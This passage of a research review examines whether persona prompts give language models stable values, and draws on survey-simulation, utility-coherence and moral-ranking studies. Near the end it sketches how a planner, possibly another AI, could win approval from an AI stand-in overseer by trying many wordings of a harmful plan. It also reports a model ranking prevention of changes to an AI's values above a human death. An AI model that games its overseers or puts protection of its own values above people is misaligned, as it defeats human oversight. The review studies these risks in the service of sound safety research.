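The researchers subtracted each question's average human answer from both the person's answer and the model's prediction, so that the model got no credit for knowing how people typically answer that question. They then squared the correlation between the two remainders to get the share of the variation in people's departures from the average that the model's predictions explain. In the Megastudy, they compared GPT-4.1's predictions when it was given four levels of detail about each participant. The fullest description contained the participant's demographics, personality measures, results on cognitive tasks and economic preferences.

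| Description in the prompt | Approximate length in tokens | Explained at temperature 0 | Explained at the default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0.10% | 0.60% |
| Demographics | 120 | 2.19% | 2.21% |
| Psychological summary | 500 | 2.50% | 3.69% |
| Full survey records | 2,100 | 4.44% | 3.05% |

At temperature 0, replacing the demographics with the full records doubled the explained share. At the default temperature, the full records did worse than the summary. Changing the temperature shifted the full-record result by 1.4 percentage points, more than its 0.8-point gain over demographics at the default temperature. Newer models did not do better, and GPT-5 with the full records explained only as much as GPT-4.1 with demographics alone.

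The effect is small but real. When the researchers scored each prediction against a different participant in the same study, the share fell from 4.44% to no more than 0.04% in any of 10,000 reshufflings.

The records also contain information that the models did not use. A regression on the same records explained 9.0% in the Megastudy and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, against 4.4% and 5.3% for the models. The regression had learned from other participants' answers how the records relate to each question, while the models had to guess.

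### How much of a person is general

If people's departures from the average were mostly random, even good predictions would explain only a low share of them. Twin-2K-500 can be used to test this because its participants answered 49 of the questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. The researchers treated the part of a departure that appeared both times as stable and the rest as noise. Noise accounted for 38.8% of the variance, so any prediction could explain at most 61.2%.

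They then split the stable part in two. A person's general tendency to answer higher or lower than others on every question made up 6.4% of the variance. The person's reactions to particular questions, such as being stricter than most about tax evasion and more lenient than most about littering, made up 54.8%. GPT-4.1-mini recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the question-specific part. The participants' own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 88% of the first and 58% of the second.

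In the Megastudy, a person's general tendency across all questions accounted for a larger share of the variance, 13.4%. A description of someone's overall character can explain no more than that unless it includes something relevant to the particular question. Megastudy participants answered only once, so the researchers assumed that 61.2% of the variance was stable there too, which leaves 47.8% for question-specific reactions. GPT-4.1 with the full records recovered 9% of that question-specific share. If only 30% of the variance were stable, the question-specific share would be 16.6%, and the model would have recovered about a quarter of it.

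Results were poor except on political questions. On ten Twin-2K-500 questions about participants' own support for policies, GPT-4.1-mini recovered roughly a quarter of the question-specific part. On the 29 questions outside the policy task, it recovered less than 1%, although people's reactions to those questions were almost as stable. In the election survey, GPT-3's predictions explained 21% of the variance in ideology and 19% in party identification, but only 5% in political interest and almost none in patriotism.

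The objection is therefore partly right. Details help when they are relevant to the question, and survey records are probably more relevant to policy views than to most other subjects. *Item-Mean Surrogates* doesn't establish whether, on those other subjects, the records lack the relevant information or the model fails to use it. None of its datasets consists of moral dilemmas.

### Stated values and over-determination

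Suchecki and Florès put this kind of information directly into the prompt by including each respondent's ratings of personal values. Seven of the 15 outcomes are at least partly political or moral, with two on immigration, two on authority, two on climate change and one on income redistribution. Three more concern interest and influence in politics. The other five are neither moral nor political judgments, with three on trust in people, one on religiosity and one on life satisfaction.

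Personas had substantial effects when the prompt included values. Averaged over the 15 questions, the variation that personas produced in the models' answers was 62% of the total human variance for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini, compared with 19% in the people themselves. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination, meaning that the persona determines the model's answer far more strongly than that of the person described.

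The stated values caused most of the excess. They accounted for 37% of the variation that the attributes could predict in people's answers, 53% in Gemini's and 70% in GPT-5-mini's. When GPT-5-mini was asked whether children should learn obedience, for example, the rating for "doing what is told and following rules" alone produced 82% as much variation as people's answers show in total. On income redistribution, the rating for equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers and 14% in people's, and country was the best predictor of people's answers.

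To check that the models depended on these lines, Suchecki and Florès removed the three most influential attributes for each question from 1,000 GPT-5-mini personas. The variation due to the persona fell by about half. It fell by a similar amount when they kept the three lines but replaced the ratings with "not recorded", so the shorter prompt was not the main cause. The model relied more heavily on the remaining attributes, and this offset 14% to 19% of the loss.

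Stronger persona effects did not make the models match individuals closely. A regression on the 31 attributes, fitted to human answers, predicted people's answers with a correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.28 and 0.26 for the models. The prompt therefore contained useful information that the models weighted badly, much as GPT-4o overstated the political divide on the Moral Machine. The models' answers were closer to the typical answer for a profile than real people's answers were. They were also more correlated across questions. The 15 questions produced about ten independent patterns of response in people and about five in each model.

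Some of the default leaning also remained. Each persona copied a real respondent, so any difference between the averages comes from the model. On average, the personas agreed less than the respondents that children should learn obedience, by 0.41 standard deviations in Gemini and 0.58 in GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's personas were also 0.56 standard deviations more open to immigrants of a different ethnic group.

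Asking a persona the same question repeatedly reproduces little of the variation among people who share its attributes. Suchecki and Florès put the same questions to 1,000 GPT-5-mini personas three times, and the variance between runs was only 12% of the variance in people's answers that the attributes leave unexplained.

The study had no condition with demographics alone, so it can't show how much adding the values improved the match with real people. It also always listed the values last, directly before the question, which may have increased their influence. Because it kept this order fixed and used only one wording per question, it is unclear whether the effects would hold with a different prompt.

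### A ladder of disclosure

Another way to test the objection is to reveal a profile step by step. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) did this in *Plausible but Not Valid*, using 37 models and a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. The survey's 68 questions cover attitudes to change at work, engagement and job performance, not moral or political views. The conditions start with no profile and build up to a structured one with eleven fields, including age, education, position, sector, time in the job and two ratings of recent changes at work. The study also varies how the prompt presents the profile.

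The researchers scored each simulated sample from 0 to 1 on how closely it matched the statistical properties of the real one, such as the distribution of answers and the correlations between questions. The best language model scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, a statistical model that generates artificial respondents with realistic distributions and correlations, scored 0.82 using only data from other employees. The real answers of the 100 people whose profiles the language models received scored 0.89.

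These profiles did not lead to exaggeration on the scale that Suchecki and Florès found. Changing only the persona's role at work moved answers by 0.49 standard deviations, compared with a corresponding gap of 0.46 between real employees. Changing education moved answers by 0.33, compared with a real gap of 0.44.

Their follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), helps explain why disclosure could do little here. A regression on the eleven fields, fitted to 163 other employees, predicted a person's answers only 1.0% better than the frequencies of other people's answers did. Even the fullest structured profile therefore contained almost no information about how its owner would answer. This supports the objection that demographic descriptions are thin, but it makes the survey a weak test of rich ones. The follow-up also tested 14 models that return a probability for each point of the scale,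 and all of them predicted individuals' answers worse than those frequencies did.

In the follow-up, a second sample of 100 real people got a lower overall score than the best models, so with samples of this size, the score can't be used to rank models against real respondents. The score also assesses whole samples, so a model can do well on it without matching any individual.

### Choosing attributes to fit the question

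Which attributes a description includes may matter more than how many it has. Fröhling and colleagues review earlier work that supports this. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that adding irrelevant details such as names and colour preferences lowered models' performance on some objective tasks by up to 30 percentage points. Hwang and colleagues found that using the three of a person's past opinions most similar to each question worked as well as combining demographics, ideology and 16 randomly chosen opinions. However, Xie and colleagues found that simulated survey data became more realistic as they added attributes.

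In their own study, Fröhling and colleagues selected attributes separately for each question. They compared selections based on statistical associations in the survey data with selections made by language models, using six models and four surveys from the United States and Germany. They expected the models' selections to work better, because a model may have learned connections that don't appear in a single survey.

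To test whether personas help most on questions that divide people, the researchers also had to measure how divided people were. Entropy ignores the order of the answers, so it is the same when respondents split evenly between "agree" and "strongly agree" as when they split evenly between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree". The researchers therefore used dissention, which also accounts for how far apart the answers are. It is 0.19 for the first split and 1, its maximum, for the second.

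The researchers chose 20 questions to predict from each survey, based on how much people's answers varied. General social surveys include many questions besides moral and political ones, so a result averaged over such a set isn't specific to moral judgment.

### Prompts and training

All these studies add information about a person to a prompt, and none trains a model on one person's own writing. The closest evidence is in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, which examined models that other researchers had fine-tuned on the survey answers of many people. In the Megastudy, fine-tuning raised the typical spread of GPT-4.1's answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the question-specific variance the model recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points. In Twin-2K-500, fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini reduced the recovered variance from 5.7 to 0.5 percentage points.

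A model fine-tuned on 170 of the SocSci210 studies explained 7.6% of people's departures from the average in those studies, but only 0.7% in 40 new ones. GPT-4o-mini, without this training, explained 1.8% in the new studies. The fine-tuned model learned from short answers pooled over many participants, so its poor result in new studies doesn't show what a model could learn from one person's letters, essays or recorded decisions. Participants' earlier answers show that much of an individual's judgment is stable enough to predict, but only for questions the person has already answered.

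## What the instability implies for the claim that a persona carries stable values

For a persona to carry stable values, four things must hold:

1. The persona changes the model's answers.
2. The change survives a rewording that keeps the meaning of the question.
3. The answers to different questions fit together, as they would if one set of values had produced them.
4. The answers match those of the person described.

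### How far the evidence meets the four conditions

Personas do change answers. The characters in Costa and colleagues' study changed the ratings much more than chance did, although political ideology hardly affected the ethical ratings in Xiao and colleagues' study. Much of the change also remains after rewording, at least in the small models that Zhou and colleagues tested.

Few persona studies examine how a persona's answers to different questions relate to each other, but *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B answer as more than 30 US political figures and party averages. Their example prompt gives only a name ("You are Joe Biden") and asks which of two outcomes the model would prefer. From many such choices, they calculated how strongly each simulated politician favoured each outcome. These scores had a correlation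 of 0.98 between Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and 0.13 between Sanders and Donald Trump. Unconnected answers would not produce this pattern, but the model's training data contains a great deal about these people and nothing comparable about a randomly described farmer. Persona-prompted models can also be too coherent. In Suchecki and Florès's study, their answers were more closely correlated across questions than people's were.

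Models do worst at matching the person a prompt describes. Suchecki and Florès's models predicted individuals' answers less well than a regression on the same attributes, and GPT-4o exaggerated the political divide on the Moral Machine.

Researchers can interpret this mixed evidence in three ways. Persona prompts may change only the model's answers, without giving it any values. The model may have stable values of its own, which the persona barely hides. Or the questionnaires may measure values too poorly to support either conclusion.

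### Surface answers without values

If a persona prompt changes only surface answers, the model is connecting words in the persona with words in the question rather than applying a general outlook. Persona effects should then be large where the description resembles the question and small elsewhere.

Several results fit this. The personas in Suchecki and Florès's study relied heavily on whichever stated value came closest to the question. In Atif and colleagues' simulated society, fewer than half of the full personas expressed their assigned values in conversation. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) added the name of a value, such as "universalism", to the items of a values questionnaire and checked whether the relevant name changed the answer more than unrelated names did. Unrelated names usually had more influence, and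 they concluded that the models could not be steered to these values. But a single abstract word gives much less detail than a persona description, so this result is weak evidence about fuller prompts.

Other results are hard to explain as word matching. Costa and colleagues' Christmas traditionalist persona scored high on purity, which has nothing to do with Christmas, so the models must have inferred a wider outlook. Persona effects also carried over to new wordings better than they would have if they depended on particular words.

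Inferring an outlook is still different from holding it. A model that only predicted how a traditionalist would answer could produce all of these results. Zhou and colleagues' comparison also suggests that role-play and prediction prompts differ mainly in how strongly the model reacts to the persona. For most practical purposes, stable and accurate predictions would be enough, but the model's predictions are only partly stable and often inaccurate.

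### Stable values of the model's own

Lee and colleagues favour the view that the model has values of its own and that a persona changes them only at the margins. If so, the model's priorities should be the same with and without a persona. In their data the two rankings were nearly the same, but the ranking with personas was averaged across personas. If devout personas move a model one way and secular personas move it the other, the average can stay near the default even though every persona has a strong effect.

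Lee and colleagues compare their finding with that of Mazeika and colleagues, who make the most ambitious case that models have values. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to saving a child from a terminal illness, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They put each pair to the model in both orders, usually ten times per prompt, and then fitted a model in which every outcome x has a utility with mean μ<sub>x</sub> and variance σ<sub>x</sub>². The probability of preferring x to y is

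P(x over y) = Φ[(μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks x 84% of the time. When such scores predict choices well, the choices are coherent, meaning that they follow one underlying ranking.

The scores predicted choices better in larger models. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle, with one outcome preferred to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the scores stayed highly correlated when the researchers translated the prompts, rephrased the question or changed the option labels.

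Models still sometimes chose by position when they had no clear preference. GPT-4o tended to pick A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it must choose, because the utility scores fit better after averaging the two orders. But averaging would also improve the fit if the model had a bias towards one letter that decided the answer whenever its preference was weak. The better fit therefore supports averaging, but it doesn't show that the bias expresses indifference.

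Two studies from 2026, neither using personas, tested how far this coherence goes. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from the same collection and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. Against the same alternative, a coherent model should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one. The table shows how often this held across all seven versions.

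| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.1% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 74.3% | 54.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 74.0% | 71.9% |
| GLM-4.5 | 70.7% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.6% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 58.2% | 25.3% |

The average over all 16 configurations was 59.5%. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome, they picked the more desirable one 97% of the time. They could tell which version was better but didn't always apply that knowledge when the alternative was a different outcome. GPT-5.4 Mini also beat the full GPT-5.4, which goes against the claim that coherence grows with scale.

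The measure is strict, because one small dip anywhere in the seven rates counts as a failure. A model that went wrong on only 8% of the steps between neighbouring versions would pass about 60% of the time. A model can also pass without responding to the differences between versions, if it always prefers the outcome to the alternative. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its choice rates were nearly flat, and with reasoning it showed a significant trend across the versions less often than any other configuration. Coherence scores were lowest on the topics people disagree about most, averaging around 40% on religion and personal freedom, well below the scores on questions of life and death.

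In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between the same 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The overall ranking barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but about 61% of the outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least one pair of tasks. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three conditions.

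They also calculated how much of one outcome the model would trade for another. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest of the five ratios was 2.47 times the lowest. Part of that gap is chance, since the highest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the lowest, but the changes in ranking passed tests that allow for chance.

The models' own values therefore look stable only in their broad order. All five models broadly kept saving lives above receiving money, and receiving money above debt. Nearly everyone shares that order, so it can't distinguish one persona from another. People differ in how they rank things of similar importance, such as loyalty and fairness, and in these experiments only the rankings of similar outcomes changed with the task.

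### Questionnaires that measure badly

If the questionnaires are at fault, answers should depend on the format as much as the content, and a method that looks reliable on average should fail on single questions. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether models' moral judgments are transitive. This is a minimal requirement, because a model must be able to rank moral values to weigh them against each other. If it judges cruelty worse than disloyalty and disloyalty worse than disrespect, it should judge cruelty worse than disrespect.

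They gave five models, without personas, pairs of one-sentence descriptions and asked which was morally worse. Each description violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity. Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers repeated these at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices per model and 60 sets in total. They read the probability of each answer directly and applied three standards:

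| Standard | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| One ranking of the principles that the model follows at least half the time on every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking that it follows at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 of 60 |
| Answers that a mixture of several rankings could produce | 13 of 60 |

GPT-5.2 did best, meeting the weakest standard in 10 of its 12 sets and the 90% standard in six. Random choices would meet the weakest standard only about 0.2% of the time, so a 60% rate is evidence of real structure, but some of that structure may come from the format. If a set always lists the principles in the same order, a model that always picks the first option produces a perfect ranking, and swapping the options in each pair reverses it. In one of Grok's sets, this swap moved physical care from first place to second-last and nearly reversed the ranking.

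Reversing the pairs changed the ranking, or changed which choices were inconsistent with it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. The models answered without reasoning, and Ajayi and colleagues' results suggest that some would have been steadier if they had reasoned.

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair, as many studies do. After averaging, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last, much like most people's. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this ranking matched none of the 12 sets of probabilities that produced it. An invented example with three principles shows how that can happen. The numbers are the probabilities that the model judges the first act to be worse.

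| Comparison | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm against disloyalty | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Harm against impurity | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Impurity against disloyalty | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

In set 1, the model's ranking from worst to least bad is harm, disloyalty, impurity. In set 2, it is impurity, harm, disloyalty. Ranking by the averages gives harm, impurity, disloyalty, which matches neither set.

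Wasson and colleagues call the averaged ranking an artifact. That seems right for averages over severity, since a mild insult and a serious one are different questions and a model may reasonably rank them differently. It is less convincing for averages over the two orders, because order has no moral meaning. Averaging over it should bring the result closer to whatever preference the model has, and Mazeika and colleagues' better fit after averaging supports this. An average over equivalent wordings can therefore recover a coarse tendency, but it can't predict the model's answer to the next single prompt, and it keeps any bias that all the wordings share.

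Bad measurement can't explain everything, because a bias shared by all personas cancels out when researchers compare them. Measurement problems so undermine claims about a model's absolute moral profile more than claims about the difference between two personas.

### People change their answers too

Defenders of the claim can reply that people's moral judgments also shift with order, wording and mood, yet we don't conclude that people have no values. Psychologists and philosophers have long argued about this in the person–situation debate, which Shaw and colleagues summarise. Situationists doubt that character traits do much to explain or predict behaviour. They cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less so. Their critics either question the experiments or redefine traits to include how a person responds to particular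 situations.

The reply depends on evidence that people and models shift by similar amounts, which requires measuring both on the same items. Shaw and colleagues found shifts in the same direction as in the human experiments, but they didn't test people on the scenarios they used, so they can't compare the sizes of the shifts. Wasson and colleagues say it is unsettled whether such effects are larger in models than in people.

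Two of the studies tested people and models on the same items, and their results differ. In Cheung and colleagues' dilemmas, most of the models tended to answer "no" regardless of what it meant, while people showed almost no such tendency. Moore and colleagues found that large models were at least as consistent as people. They compared 165 people with models including Llama 3 and GPT-4o on controversial US topics, such as euthanasia. One group of people answered several related questions on a topic, and another answered paraphrases of a single question. The inconsistency score is zero if the answers never change and 0.46 if they change completely. On related questions, people averaged 0.29 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbot averaged 0.19. Both people and chatbots were much more consistent on some topics, such as women's rights, than on euthanasia.

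The comparison with people favours the models, because the researchers recorded a single answer from each person but a probability from each model. Suppose a model supports euthanasia with a probability of 45% under one wording and 55% under another. Its inconsistency score is close to zero, although a user who asked both versions would get contradictory answers about half the time. A person who says yes to one version and no to the other gets the highest possible score. Scoring probabilities may also explain why models without chatbot training looked the most consistent of all, since a model whose probabilities stay close to 50% on every question can't get a high inconsistency score. The paraphrase test may instead favour people, who can notice that they are seeing several versions of one question in a row and repeat their first answer.

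The reply therefore partly succeeds. Perfect stability is the wrong standard for a persona, since the person described may also waver on euthanasia. A good imitation would waver on all and only the questions where that person does. Neither Moore and colleagues nor Cheung and colleagues gave the models a described person to imitate, so neither comparison shows whether a persona's shifts resemble those of the person it describes.

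### Consistent values in changing situations

The claim might still hold if a persona is defined in a way that allows for such shifts. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, define a persona as the characteristics, including traits, values and style, that persist across everything one speaker writes. Someone can write formally at work and casually to friends and remain one persona. Their way of responding to each kind of situation stays the same, so persona and situation together predict behaviour. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) makes a similar proposal as a formula, v = C(P, E), in which the values a model expresses (v) depend on the tendencies in its weights (P), the context (E) and the path its reasoning takes (C).

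Minder and colleagues' definition allows a stable persona to respond differently when the context changes in a way that could matter to a person. Someone may reasonably sound harsher on Reddit than in a school essay, and a request to write a Reddit post also implies a certain kind of writer. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. Some of the shifts they found could therefore be consistent with a stable persona under this definition.

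The definition doesn't help when the change has no meaning for the person described. A Polish farmer has no reason to judge abortion differently because "yes" comes second in a list. Unless the researcher states beforehand how the persona should respond to each situation, any pattern of answers fits the definition, because every reversal counts as a response to the situation. The formula has the same weakness until someone specifies C. Zhou and colleagues came closest to doing this when they predicted persona effects under a new wording, with partial success.

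Results from Minder and colleagues suggest that values may be hard to add late in training. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on text in which about a tenth of the documents contained short first-person reflections that followed a written list of principles. When the reflections appeared from the start, the models ranked truthfulness and justice highest in dilemmas that the training hadn't covered. When the same reflections appeared only in the last stage of pre-training, the models ranked learning and creativity highest, as they did with no reflections. A persona prompt comes after training and doesn't change the model's weights. By analogy, a prompt seems unlikely to install new priorities, though it may still bring out a character that the model learned in training. The researchers didn't test persona prompts on these models.

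### A model that stands in for a trusted person

The consequences are most serious for a model that approves or vetoes plans in place of a trusted person. Each verdict depends on a single description of the plan, usually written by someone else. If another AI system writes the plan, it can also choose the wording.

Suppose the stand-in would reject a harmful plan for most descriptions of it but approve it for 10% of them. A planner that needed only one approval and tried 20 descriptions would get it 88% of the time if the verdicts were independent. Verdicts on the same plan are probably related, so the real figure would be lower. The form of the question also matters, because a model with a bias towards "no" is cautious when asked whether to approve the plan and permissive when asked whether to stop it.

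An obvious precaution is to have someone other than the planner write several versions of each question, with the meaning of "yes" reversed in half of them, and to send any plan with conflicting verdicts to a human. This would catch many of the inconsistencies, but it would not make the stand-in's judgments match the trusted person's. A stand-in is useful only if it correctly predicts the person's reactions to particular questions, and the models in *Item-Mean Surrogates* did worst at this. Moore and colleagues note more generally that consistency is necessary but not sufficient, since a model can be consistent about the wrong values.

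All of this evidence comes from models' answers, and none of these studies tests whether a persona governs what a model does when it acts over many steps. Mazeika and colleagues came closest to testing conduct, but their test used no personas and still measured answers. They asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with their highest utility score more than 60% of the time. Shaw and colleagues cite work that found a gap between the values models state and those their actions imply, and Wasson and colleagues cite work in which models' self-reported values did not predict their later judgments.

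The gap between answers and actions is smaller for a stand-in that only gives verdicts than for a system that carries out plans itself, because the stand-in's answer is its action. But the questions in these studies are mostly between a sentence and a few paragraphs long, and nobody wrote them to win the model's approval. A real plan could run to many pages, and its author would want the model to approve it.
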